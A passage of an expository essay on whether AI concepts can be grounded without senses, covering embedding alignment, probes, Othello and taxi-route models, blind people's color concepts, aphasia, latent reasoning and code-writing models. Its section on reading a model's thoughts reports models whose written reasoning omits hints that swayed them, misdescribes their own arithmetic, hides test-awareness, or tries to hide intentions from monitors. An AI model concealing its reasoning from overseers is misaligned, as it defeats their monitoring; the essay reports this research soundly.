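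Between English and Chinese, the figures were only 32.5 percent without a dictionary and 42.7 percent with one, and other researchers soon found that the method failed almost completely from English into Finnish or Estonian. The Spanish result is still a problem for Bender and Koller, who had conceded that accurate translation learned from unpaired text would seem to contradict their conclusion. They responded that translation might not require understanding.

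*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does something similar with whole passages and different embedding models. Small networks translate each model's embeddings into a shared space and then into the other model's format. They are trained so that the results look like the other model's real embeddings, a round trip ends near its starting point, and the similarities between passages are preserved. The networks learned from separate sets of a million passages, with no passage matched to its counterpart. For pairs of models whose embeddings could not be compared directly, 82 to 100 percent of translated embeddings were closer to the correct passage than to any of the other 8,191 in the batch.

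The same networks did much worse on medical records, where the score for one pair of models fell to 1 percent. A map learned from everyday questions and encyclopedia answers evidently does not work for every subject.

All of this compares text with other text, but in 2020 Brett Roads and Bradley Love compared text with pictures. For several hundred kinds of object, they took one set of similarities from word embeddings and another from which objects appear together in photographs. When they paired the words with the photographed objects, the two sets of similarities tended to agree better the more pairs were correct. But people had labeled the objects in the photographs, so human concepts had already shaped the visual similarities.

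Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, came closer to Bender and Koller's test. They used networks that turn photographs into embeddings, including DINOv2, which was trained on images without words. They averaged its embeddings for each of ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, and did the same for text embeddings of the categories' names. Then they looked for the pairing of image and text embeddings with the least mismatch, as in the example of the four tokens. Random pairing would get 10 percent of the categories right on average. The best results with DINOv2 were 80 percent on one set of photographs and 100 percent on another.

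Larger sets were harder to match. The method could accurately match some sets of up to about 40 categories, but the researchers had used the correct answers to choose categories that the two kinds of model represented similarly. They expected the method not to work for abstract ideas such as freedom of speech, since no photograph shows them. They also said that symmetry can make matches ambiguous.

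Their comparison of search methods bears on Yudkowsky's other doubt, about whether a learner could get from easy patterns to meaning in small steps. On one ten-category problem, the best-fitting pairing was entirely correct, but methods that got stuck at a fairly good fit identified only about a fifth to two-fifths of the categories. Getting close to the best fit was therefore little help. This would be discouraging if a model had to find the pairing from nothing, but in practice a few known pairs provide a start. *SOTAlign* (Roschmann, Krzakala and colleagues, 2026) used a small number of captioned images to find a rough match between a vision model and a language model, then refined it with large amounts of unpaired images and text.

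There is now some theory to explain why this works. The Platonic representation hypothesis holds that networks trained on different kinds of data converge on the same picture of the world. For one family of training methods, *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that images and text will yield the same representations up to a rotation if both depict one world and the examples paired in training describe the same states of it. Ordinary writing does not meet that condition very well because it leaves out most of what a photograph shows, which may be why language models match vision models only partly. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026) still claims approximate agreement up to a rotation.

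*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) presents findings of this kind as a reply to the octopus argument. They refute the claim that text contains no information about what words refer to. An octopus that later came ashore could use the statistics it had learned from text to work out which things were coconuts, perhaps after someone had named a few other objects for it. But while it stays in the sea, it cannot pick out a coconut. The findings weaken the renaming argument more, since that argument allowed the reader to have experience of the world. It may still be right about hand-written semantic nets, which have far fewer links for each word than a library has sentences containing it.

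### What a probe can find

These experiments compare similarities from the outside. To find out whether a model has picked up a particular fact, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, on the network's internal activity. Suppose that they want to know whether a model represents where cities are. They give it the names of thousands of cities and record the list of numbers *h* that each name produces in one layer of the network. On some of the cities, they fit a formula such as

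predicted latitude = *w* · *h* + *b*,

which multiplies each number in *h* by its own weight in *w*, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. They then try the formula on the remaining cities. A common score is

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average),

which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average latitude.

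A high probe score shows that the probe can read the information from the network, but not that the model uses it. A powerful probe may also compute the answer itself from other information in the network, so researchers compare its score with the score on an untrained network, or keep the probe too simple to compute much. The best check is to change the model's internal activity and see whether its output changes accordingly.

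A probe can show that a network contains information about redness, but Yudkowsky wanted more from a concept. His kernel for "red" had to recognize red things and turn an imagined lemon red. The information a probe finds might not be enough for either task.

### Colors, a board game and a map

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues tested text-only models on the color names that 51 American English speakers had given to 330 colored chips. They compared the models' internal representations of the names with the chips' positions in a standard color space, which places colors that look alike close together. The two arrangements matched to a statistically significant degree, more closely for warm colors than for cool ones. The result shows that text preserves some of the structure of color, but it doesn't show that a model trained on text could pick out a red object.

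In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 some of the missing connection by showing it a few dozen colors, each written as three numbers for red, green and blue and followed by its name. They then asked it to name other colors. The largest model often could, even when they rotated the whole color space, which changed all the numbers but kept the relations between colors. It did worse when they assigned colors at random. GPT-3 seems to have already had a usable representation of how colors relate to each other, and to have needed only a few examples to match it to the numbers. It had the color names before it learned which numbers went with them, whereas the AI in Yudkowsky's key game had color detectors first and might learn the name later.

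A game gives a cleaner test because researchers know its exact state. In Othello, two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over each other's discs by trapping them in a line. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, of the kind used for language models, on lists of moves such as "D3, C5" from 20 million randomly generated games. They gave it no information about the board or the rules. After training, the move it ranked highest was illegal only about 0.01 percent of the time. When the team left every game with one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data and tested the network on those games, the rate was still only 0.02 percent, so memory alone cannot explain its success.

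The team then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty:

| Network and probe | Squares read incorrectly |
|---|---|
| Untrained network, more flexible probe | 26.2% |
| Trained network, simple linear probe | about 20% |
| Trained network, more flexible probe | 1.7% |

Because the probe had to be flexible, it might have been working out the board position itself instead of reading it from the network. But when the team altered the network's activity so that the probe read one disc as having changed color, the network's predictions shifted to moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probe had failed. The network tracks discs as "mine" and "yours", which swap colors each turn, rather than as black and white. A linear probe trained to detect "mine" and "yours" is almost always right.

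Spiegel, in The Gradient, doubts that this extends to language, because a list of Othello moves determines the board completely, whereas a description of a kitchen always leaves something out. Later analysis also found that the network relies partly on shortcuts. One treats square B4 as empty if the move B4 has not appeared before A4, which is wrong in some games. Both points are fair. The shortcuts are a reason for caution in calling what the network learned a "model", but a large set of them that matches the board on nearly every square is still much more than a list of common phrases.

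Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark (2023) looked for knowledge of the real world in Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. Linear probes on the largest model predicted the latitude and longitude of nearly 40,000 places worldwide with an *R*² of 0.91, and the years in which historical figures died with an *R*² of 0.84. For places within New York City, *R*² was below 0.5. When they left a whole country out of the probe's training, the probe tended to put that country's cities in the right direction from other places but at the wrong position.

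The model has no direct experience of places, so this spatial information must have come from text. It is less clear how much the model had to infer. Encyclopedias print coordinates and dates, so it could have learned many of them directly, and a probe does not show which ones it inferred.

### Good directions from a bad map

A model can also predict very well while its representation of the world is incoherent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always produced legal turns, and probes could identify the taxi's current intersection fairly well from the models' internal activity. By both measures, the models seemed to have learned the street layout.

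The team then tested whether the models' predictions were consistent with any real street map. A consistent model should allow the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination ahead, and different continuations after routes that end at different intersections. The models often failed these tests. When the team reconstructed the map that the predictions implied, it contained streets that do not exist, some running over others at impossible angles. When the team forced an unexpected turn about one time in a hundred, the share of valid routes from a model trained on the shortest routes fell from nearly all to about two thirds.

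The training data made a large difference. Models trained on random wandering through the streets were much more robust than those trained on efficient routes, and an Othello network did better on the same kind of test after training on random games than on championship games. Random moves reach unusual situations that sensible moves avoid. Most human writing resembles the efficient routes, since people seldom describe what no one would think of doing. An AI that explores for itself, as Yudkowsky's would have done, can investigate those situations directly.

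In 2025 the same group trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits almost perfectly, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity. Its predictions fitted different formulas for different sets of planets, and none of the formulas made physical sense, whereas a model that had found the law could have applied it to all of them. This is the best evidence for something like the lookup table in Yudkowsky's story about addition. The model had accurate data, so a lack of senses did not cause the failure.

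### What people born blind know about color

People who have never seen a color learn about color mainly from what others say. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind child, Kelli, who knew by about age five that people find out a thing's color by looking, and that objects have colors but ideas do not. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier studies that also found that people with little or no sight from birth have color concepts similar to sighted people's.

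In 2019, Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues asked blind and sighted adults about the appearance of animals. The two groups disagreed most about color, although sighted people find color the easiest feature to put into words. The blind participants seemed to infer an animal's looks from the kind of animal it was, which works better for shape and texture than for color. In a 2021 study, blind adults again agreed less with sighted adults about the colors of particular things, but they reasoned about color in the same way. Both groups thought two bananas, or two stop signs, were more likely to share a color than two cars, and they applied the same reasoning to invented objects.

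Blind people learn what color is for and how it varies, but they miss some individual facts, presumably because nobody thinks to mention them. A language model is trained on enough text to pick up many of those facts as well. But blind people can touch and hear the things others talk about, and can ask questions. Their example shows that a person can learn concepts without one of the senses, which is a much weaker claim than that concepts can be learned from text alone.

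In the design's terms, a blind person can combine "red" with other concepts and reason about the result, but cannot use it to recognize a red object by sight or to picture one. Yudkowsky wanted a single pattern to do all of these jobs. Blind people can do some of them without the others, which suggests that the jobs are easier to separate than he thought.

### Touch, taste and movement

Xu and colleagues compared language models with people across about 4,400 words. The models answered the same questions as human volunteers, such as how exciting or calming a word is, how much people experience a flower by smelling it, or how much they experience it through actions of the torso. The researchers sorted the 18 kinds of rating into three groups and checked, for each kind, whether a model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. This table counts the ratings on which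 they found no evidence that it did:

| Model | Images in training | General ratings, such as emotion and size (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The text-only models never reached the human standard for the senses or for movement, as Yudkowsky would have predicted. Whether a word was concrete or abstract did not explain this pattern. But the models' ratings were still related to people's on many of the sensory scales, so text carries some sensory information.

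Images seem to help. The more closely a kind of rating is tied to vision in people, the more GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5, and this relationship accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in improvement. For Gemini's improvement on PaLM, it accounted for 26 percent. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in size and in much else that OpenAI has not disclosed, but a general improvement would not obviously favor visual ratings, so images are a plausible part of the explanation. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) raise the possibility that language already encodes a great deal of sensory experience, which would blur the line between knowledge from words and knowledge from the senses.

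Some of the gap may also come from how models answer. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, extra training on numerical human ratings, with no sensory input. They measured how well the distances between words in the model's ratings correlated with those in people's ratings. For English words that were not in the training set, the correlation rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

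Most of that improvement could come from the model learning how the rating scale works and which words people score highly. But training on Dutch ratings of the senses, with no ratings of movement, raised the correlation for movement on English words from 0.105 to 0.345, which suggests that the model already had some relevant information. This is only suggestive, because people's ratings for the senses and for movement tend to go together. Training on questions and answers about the senses, instead of ratings, helped far less.

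GPT-4o-mini can process images, but before the extra training its ratings for vision correlated slightly negatively with people's. Being able to process images evidently does not guarantee that a model will describe visual experience as people do.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties that come to mind for abstract concepts such as "justice". Across 21 models, it also found a large and consistent gap between how models and people ground these concepts. Some of the models contained features related to the senses, internal states and social life. A model may therefore hold information about how people experience a concept but not use it when listing properties.

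### Adding pictures to the words

The most capable models no longer learn from text alone, so developers do not need to settle whether text would have been enough. A common approach is to train a language model on text and a vision network separately, then connect them using images with captions. The model learns to use words in sentences before it links them to visible things. Yudkowsky had objected to this order when AI researchers connected semantic nets to cameras. The approach works much better with language models, whose internal arrangement of words already roughly fits the visible world.

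Spiegel objects to the result on grounds that Yudkowsky might have shared. He argues that training separate networks for text, vision and action and then joining them loses connections in the original experience, and that a shared embedding cannot hold everything a concept involves. One picture can have many captions, some more abstract than others, and one instruction can fit many movements. He would prefer a single system that learns by acting and develops specialized parts along the way. He also points out that models learn from concepts people have already worked out and get little practice at forming their own. None of the studies of words and pictures had a model perform a physical task, such as tying a knot, so they don't test his forecast that the approach would not produce human-level physical skill.

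The vision experiments offer some support for Yudkowsky's own ordering of concepts before language. DINOv2 learned to place pictures of cats near each other without being given the word. Schnaus and colleagues used a standard clustering method to sort its embeddings of unlabeled photographs into ten groups, and only then matched the groups with category names. The resulting classifier labeled up to 51 percent of the photographs correctly, against 10 percent by chance, without any labeled examples. That is poor by the standards of ordinary image recognition, but it is a working example of categories that formed from experience and were named later.

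## Whether thinking needs words

Yudkowsky's design assumed that a mind could combine concepts into thoughts, and thoughts into plans, without putting any of them into sentences. Some philosophers disagree, holding that every thought capable of being true or false needs language, and the linguist Noam Chomsky has argued for decades that people use language mainly for thinking and secondarily for talking.

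A weaker version of the view that thinking needs words is that sentences might only speed up reasoning that would work without them. Another is that children might need language to develop some ways of thinking, which adults could then use without it. This second possibility is the most awkward for the design, because its AI would have to develop without language. Adults who lost language after learning it normally cannot show whether this is possible.

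### People who lose their language

A stroke can leave a person unable to produce or understand sentences, a condition called aphasia. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, reviewed studies of people who had lost much of their vocabulary and grammar. Some of them could still solve mathematical problems, reason about logic and causes, find their way around and work out what another person believed. In 2005, for instance, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men who could not reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The man killed the lion", but could still do subtractions in which the order of the numbers matters, and arithmetic with brackets.

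Brain scans of healthy people support the same conclusion. A set of areas, mostly on the left side of the brain, responds to both word meanings and sentence structure when someone reads, listens, speaks, writes or signs. Researchers can locate these areas in each person by comparing brain activity for sentences with activity for nonsense words, then measure the same areas during other tasks. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, the areas show little activity during arithmetic, formal logic, tests of working memory and judgements about other people's minds. They also show little activity when programmers read code, which engages a network that people also use for mathematics and unfamiliar problems. This fits Yudkowsky's complaint that the human brain has no area for code.

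People can also have good language skills despite impaired reasoning. Some people with brain damage have trouble solving problems but speak normally, and people with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have intellectual disabilities but close to typical language.

This is strong evidence against the claim that adults reason in sentences. It is weaker evidence about long deliberation, such as planning a building or a proof over weeks, because people in scanners do short tasks. A person with aphasia may also be using concepts that she first acquired through language. The nearest human parallel to Yudkowsky's AI is a deaf child whose hearing parents do not sign, and who may go years with almost no language. Fedorenko and colleagues say that such people can still learn mathematics, build causal chains and learn a great deal about the world, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. The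 review also mentions experiments in which labels helped. Young children, for example, were better at comparing sizes when an adult called the bigger object "daddy" and the smaller one "baby". So a tag may help a learner notice what a concept is about, which is a slightly larger role than the design gave it.

Watumull, in *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, replied to the review that language creates thoughts as well as expressing them, and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Someone with this view could argue that aphasia destroys the route from inner language to speech but leaves the inner language intact. But the areas that Fedorenko and colleagues describe process word meanings and grammar in speech, writing and signing alike, so an inner language should use them too, and they show little activity when people think. The review also argues that if thoughts were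 sentences, they should be as ambiguous as sentences are. The word "pen" has two meanings, but a person thinking about a pen does not wonder which kind she has in mind.

### People without number words

Number is the hardest case for the design, because Yudkowsky had described how an AI could learn "five" before it had the word. The Pirahã, a small group in the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language with no word for five. In 2004 the psychologist Peter Gordon reported that they made more errors in matching groups of objects as the groups grew beyond two or three.

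Michael Frank and colleagues, including Fedorenko and Gibson, repeated the tasks in 2008. They found that Pirahã has no word for any exact quantity, not even "one". Participants were shown a row of spools of thread and had to put down the same number of balloons. They made almost no errors with up to ten spools when the spools stayed in view. When the experimenter hid the spools first, or dropped nuts one at a time into a can, their answers were only roughly right. The team concluded that number words are a technology for keeping track of exact quantities across time and space.

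The results fit the steps of Yudkowsky's path to "five" well. People seem to need no number words to pair things off and notice what is left over, but the last step, keeping a remembered group of five as a standard, fails without them. A computer has an advantage at this step because it can store a group of five billiard balls exactly and for as long as its programmers like. If people need the word mainly as an aid to memory, an AI might not need it at all.

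But two other studies suggest that the difficulty starts earlier. In 2012 Caleb Everett and Keren Madora found errors with more than three objects, even when the objects stayed in view. They pointed out that people in the village Frank's team had visited had received some lessons with invented number words. In 2011 Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues had tested four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language, spoken or signed, and who communicated with their own gestures, known as homesign. They had jobs and handled money among people who counted. But for groups larger than three, they often made small errors when they held up fingers to show how many things they had seen, and when they matched one group to another.

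The homesigners seriously qualify the claim that people can learn mathematics without language. They are also a problem for the design's teaching method. Yudkowsky wanted to put the AI in situations where it needed the concept of five, and these adults had been in such situations all their lives, with the fingers of each hand as a standard group of five. But nobody had drilled them with feedback after every choice, as his microtasks would drill the AI, so his method might still work where ordinary life did not. The human evidence shows only that people rarely form the concept by themselves.

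They may lack a symbol rather than a language. Fedorenko and colleagues note that people can compress the sight of nine objects into the word "nine", but that the numeral 9 would work as well, and that arithmetic with numerals does not activate the brain's language areas. An AI could make up such symbols for its own use, even with no one to talk to. If it stored its standard group of five objects as concept 340, it would have a compact label for five.

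### Opposites in three languages

Research on language models can test whether a system that learned from sentences goes on to think in sentences. It cannot show that concepts can form without words, because the models got their concepts from words. In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku arrived at its answers.

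The numbers inside a model are hard to interpret individually because each takes part in many unrelated calculations. The team trained a second network to imitate the model's calculations using some 30 million features. Training pushed each feature to be inactive most of the time, and many features each responded to one recognizable thing. For any prompt, the team could then graph which features had increased or decreased the activity of which others. The imitation is imperfect, so the graphs are only hypotheses, and the team tested them by changing the corresponding activity in the original model.

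In one experiment, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Features specific to each language were active near the input and the output. In between, largely the same features were active in all three languages, including some for smallness, opposites and largeness. When the researchers replaced the activity for "opposite" with activity for "synonym", the model gave a word meaning "little" in each language. When they replaced "small" with "hot", it gave a word for "cold". They could also change the language of the answer without changing its meaning.

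This is much like Yudkowsky's green hot dog, with words only at the input and the output. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the more capable model, shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. But the shared features were more strongly connected to English output than to output in other languages. The team said their method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

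### Silent steps tied to words

A later method looks for the connection to words directly. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) summarizes the findings for general readers, and the full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, explains the method, which it calls the Jacobian lens. Suppose that *h* is the list of numbers at some middle layer of a model. Leaving out a rescaling step, the lens gives every word in the model's vocabulary a score:

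score = *u* · (*J h*).

*J* is a table of numbers describing how a small change in *h* shifts the model's final layer, at the current word and at later ones, averaged over a thousand texts. *u* is the list of numbers the model uses to score that word for output. A high score means *h* tends to make the model say the word at some point if the occasion arises. Without the averaging, the lens would mostly pick out whatever the model was about to say next.

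The team gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". "Spider" scored highly in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the team swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in *h* and changed nothing else, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time. In the Chinese version of the question about opposites, the English words "big" and "bigger" scored highly before the Chinese answer came out. Swapping them for "long" and "longer" made the model answer with the Chinese word for "long".

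A skeptic could object that a method built to find words will find words. The researchers tried to deal with this by constructing a representation of each hidden step without the lens, from the model's average activity on several prompts that implied the same thing. They split it into a part that the lens could express in words, which accounted for only 10 to 15 percent of the variation, and the remainder. Then they swapped the parts separately, on 90 questions:

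| What the team exchanged | Answers that changed as expected |
|---|---|
| The lens's own directions for the two words | 60% |
| The part expressible in words | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the part expressible in words held fixed | 6% |

So the small part connected to words largely determines the answers to these questions, and the large remainder affects them mainly through that part. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that words are tags a mind can do without.

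The words active inside the model also differ from inner speech, since up to about 25 can be meaningfully active at once, in no particular order and with no grammar to connect them. Much of what the model does doesn't depend on them. When the team gave it a passage in Spanish and exchanged the active word "Spanish" for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Suppressing the active words altogether left the model's fluency largely intact but harmed its more complex reasoning. In people, reasoning can survive the loss of the brain's language areas, whereas these models stay fluent but reason worse without their word-linked concepts, presumably because they had only words (and later pictures) to build their concepts from.

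Numbers were an exception here too. When the team swapped one item for another in questions about countries, months, animals and small numbers, the swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers in a way unconnected to the words for them, which would fit Yudkowsky's view, or the lens may be using the wrong directions to find them. The paper leaves both explanations open. The lens also covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and it is unreliable in the early layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, described a version that discards much of the noise and finds hidden steps more reliably.

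### What written reasoning adds

If models can reason silently, it is not obvious why they do so much better when they write their reasoning down. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google gave PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, eight school mathematics problems with their answers, followed by a new problem. PaLM solved 18 percent of the problems in a standard test called GSM8K. When the examples also included the working, the model wrote out its own working, called a chain of thought, and solved 57 percent.

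This is partly because of how the network is built. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, so a model with *L* layers can carry out at most about *L* steps in sequence before it has to produce something. If it first writes *n* tokens, each of them is fed back in at the first layer, and the limit rises to about *n* × *L*. The Jacobian lens shows such steps on a small scale. When Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 reached the top of the lens's list a little over two thirds of the way through the layers, 42 followed about 8 percent of the network's depth later, and 49 appeared there only at the end. A much longer sum would need more steps than the layers allow.

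Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and swaps pairs of cups hundreds of times. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap only has to handle one swap at a time. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that writing intermediate steps extends what transformers can compute. Under standard assumptions, a transformer that must answer at once cannot track arbitrarily long sequences of this kind. If it can write enough intermediate steps, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer solves in a reasonable (polynomial) number of steps.

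That proof doesn't require the steps to be in English. Yudkowsky warned in 2002 that "we tried it and it didn't work" was too general an argument against AI without senses, because it would count equally against AI that could not recognize faces. The same caution applies to inferring from the success of chains of thought that thinking needs words. Chains of thought give the model more sequential steps and a record it can look back at. Yudkowsky's design would have provided both without words, through its changing mental images and the computer's exact records.

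There is some evidence that human language slightly hinders reasoning. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model, R1-Zero, that it had trained by rewarding correct answers, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a competition for able high-school students rose from 16 to 71 percent, but its reasoning became hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek rewarded the next version for staying in one language, and found that this made the model slightly worse.

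However, R1-Zero had already learned from an enormous amount of writing, including people's worked solutions, before DeepSeek began rewarding it. Such examples are the one advantage of written reasoning that the design had no substitute for. An AI that had grown up among billiard balls would have had to discover for itself how to break a problem into parts or check an answer.

### Reasoning without writing it down

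In latent reasoning, a model's intermediate steps stay in its internal numbers. Shibo Hao and colleagues, mostly at Meta, published a simple version called Coconut in December 2024. Normally a model turns its final layer's output into a token, and only that token goes back in. Coconut instead feeds the final layer's whole list of numbers back in as the next input, so the model doesn't lose information by having to choose a word.

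They tested it with the small model GPT-2 on school mathematics and on made-up logic puzzles in which the solver has to search through a network of statements such as "Every lempus is a scrompus":

| How the team trained GPT-2 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Logic puzzles (ProsQA) |
|---|---|---|
| To answer at once | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| To write out its reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| To reason in numbers (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
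| Coconut, without written reasoning to start from | 14.4% | 76.1% |

Reasoning in numbers worked much better on the puzzles. A written step commits the model to one path through the statements, while a list of numbers can keep several paths open until some of them turn out to be dead ends. Hanlin Zhu and colleagues later proved that, for a network of *n* points, a small model reasoning in numbers needs only about as many steps as the longest of the shortest routes between points. The best known method with written steps needs on the order of *n*².

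On mathematics, Coconut did worse than written reasoning, though it used about a third as many steps. The bottom row of the table matters most for the design, because it shows that GPT-2 learned to reason without words only when its training began with written solutions. The team replaced the sentences in those solutions with numbers, one step at a time. When they left out this stage, the model did no better than if it had answered at once.

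Later systems have closed some of the gap. In 2025 Zhenyi Shen and colleagues trained a model called CODI to reason in numbers while it also learned to reason in words, and trained the two to match just before the answer. A CODI model the size of GPT-2 came within half a percentage point of written reasoning on GSM8K, but a larger one still fell short. Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can run the same group of layers many times before it produces a token. It did not need examples of written reasoning to imitate, and its scores improved when it repeated the layers more often. Ouro, a family of models that a team led by ByteDance released in October 2025, works in a similar way. Its versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched ordinary models of up to 12 billion on many tests. The team found that the repetition helped the models use facts better but not store more of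 them. All of these systems learned from text, so they provide evidence about how a mind can reason but not about where its concepts can come from.

Meta's Large Concept Model, also from December 2024, is less like Yudkowsky's design than it sounds. It converts each sentence into an embedding of 1,024 numbers, meant to be the same in any of 200 languages, and predicts the embedding of the next sentence, which a separate decoder turns into words. Meta calls these embeddings concepts, but in the 2002 terminology they would be thoughts, since a sentence combines several concepts for one occasion, and the model has no smaller units to recombine.

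Meta mainly tested the model on summarizing, using a score for how closely a summary's wording follows one written by a person. After fine-tuning in English only, a version with 7 billion parameters scored 23.5 on English news articles, against 20.7 for Llama 3.1, an ordinary model of about the same size. Across six languages that both models supported, the average scores were 20.2 and 19.7. These results are respectable for a first attempt and suggest that what the model learned in English carried over to other languages. However, they provide very little evidence about reasoning, and Meta's team acknowledged that the model was still far behind the best ordinary ones.

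### Reading a model's thoughts

Yudkowsky wanted to record his AI's thoughts and translate them for its programmers. A chain of thought is already in English, but it cannot fully replace this translation because a model does not always reason in the way it writes. In their 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku add 36 and 59. Inside the model, one set of features estimated the size of the answer while another worked out that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the one.

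In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning shows what influenced their answers. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favored a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39 percent of the time.

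These questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing much down. But Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that when a task is too hard to do silently, a model has to write out the necessary steps. They found that models struggled to hide their intentions from a monitor in such cases. This is probably right, but it gives less protection as models become able to do more silently, which is already happening. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cited OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

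So researchers have returned to something like the 2002 proposal, and now train networks to do the translating. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, started with two copies of the model they wanted to study. One copy receives a list of numbers *h* from inside the model and writes a description of it. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the numbers:

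*h* → description → *ĥ*.

Training rewards the pair for making *ĥ* close to *h*, which they can do only if the description carries the information in *h*. Nobody has to label concepts by hand, and the descriptions can be whole sentences, whereas the Jacobian lens gives single words. When Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed such findings by other means.

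The training does not directly reward a description for being true, so the method could mislabel a concept, just as Yudkowsky's programmers could have. If the second network has learned which numbers usually go with the word "five", it will still produce the right reconstruction from a wrong description. In the team's tests, the descriptions did become more informative as training went on.

Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that translating a model's internal activity into text was proving tractable, and that such tools were becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs on deployed models. His team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

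## Whether language or self-improving code came first

Programs that improve other programs are much older than language models. Optimizing compilers date from the 1950s, and EURISKO was revising its own heuristics by the early 1980s. But the first programs that could attempt almost any programming task were language models, and by 2026 they were doing much of the work of building their successors.

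### From predicting text to writing programs

After training GPT-3 in 2020, OpenAI's researchers noticed that it could write simple Python programs from English descriptions, although they had not designed it to write code. It could presumably do this because some of the web pages in its training data contained code. They then trained a smaller model of the same kind, called Codex, on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers publish their work.

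In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3 and Codex on 164 small programming problems. Each problem gave the name of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the team ran the models' code to see whether it worked. GPT-3 solved none of the problems, while Codex solved 28.8 percent on the first try and about 70 percent when given a hundred tries at each.

Codex could not run the code it wrote, but an agent can, because its developers connect the model to a computer where it can open files, run tests, read the error messages and try again. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench to test whether models could repair existing software, using more than two thousand problem reports on real Python projects. The best model they tried, Claude 2, fixed about 2 percent of the problems.

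By June 2026 Claude was writing 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article also cites METR, a non-profit that tests AI capabilities. METR measures the length of tasks an AI can reliably complete alone, based on how long they would take a person. That length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously.

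### What words did for code

In Yudkowsky's design, the programmers would probably have had to explain to a young AI what its code was for. Language models learned what code is for from the writing around it, such as the user instructions, bug reports and comments in a typical GitHub project. For example, the comment "skip weekends" might appear above a line that checks whether the day's number is greater than five. A model that learns to predict that line from the comment has learned something about how programmers turn a purpose into instructions.

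Many projects also contain tests, such as a line stating that add(2, 3) should equal 5. Bender and Koller argued that a system could not learn meaning from form alone, but they accepted that such tests give a learner partial grounding if it can recognize what they are. Unlike code, most writing does not come with examples of what it does.

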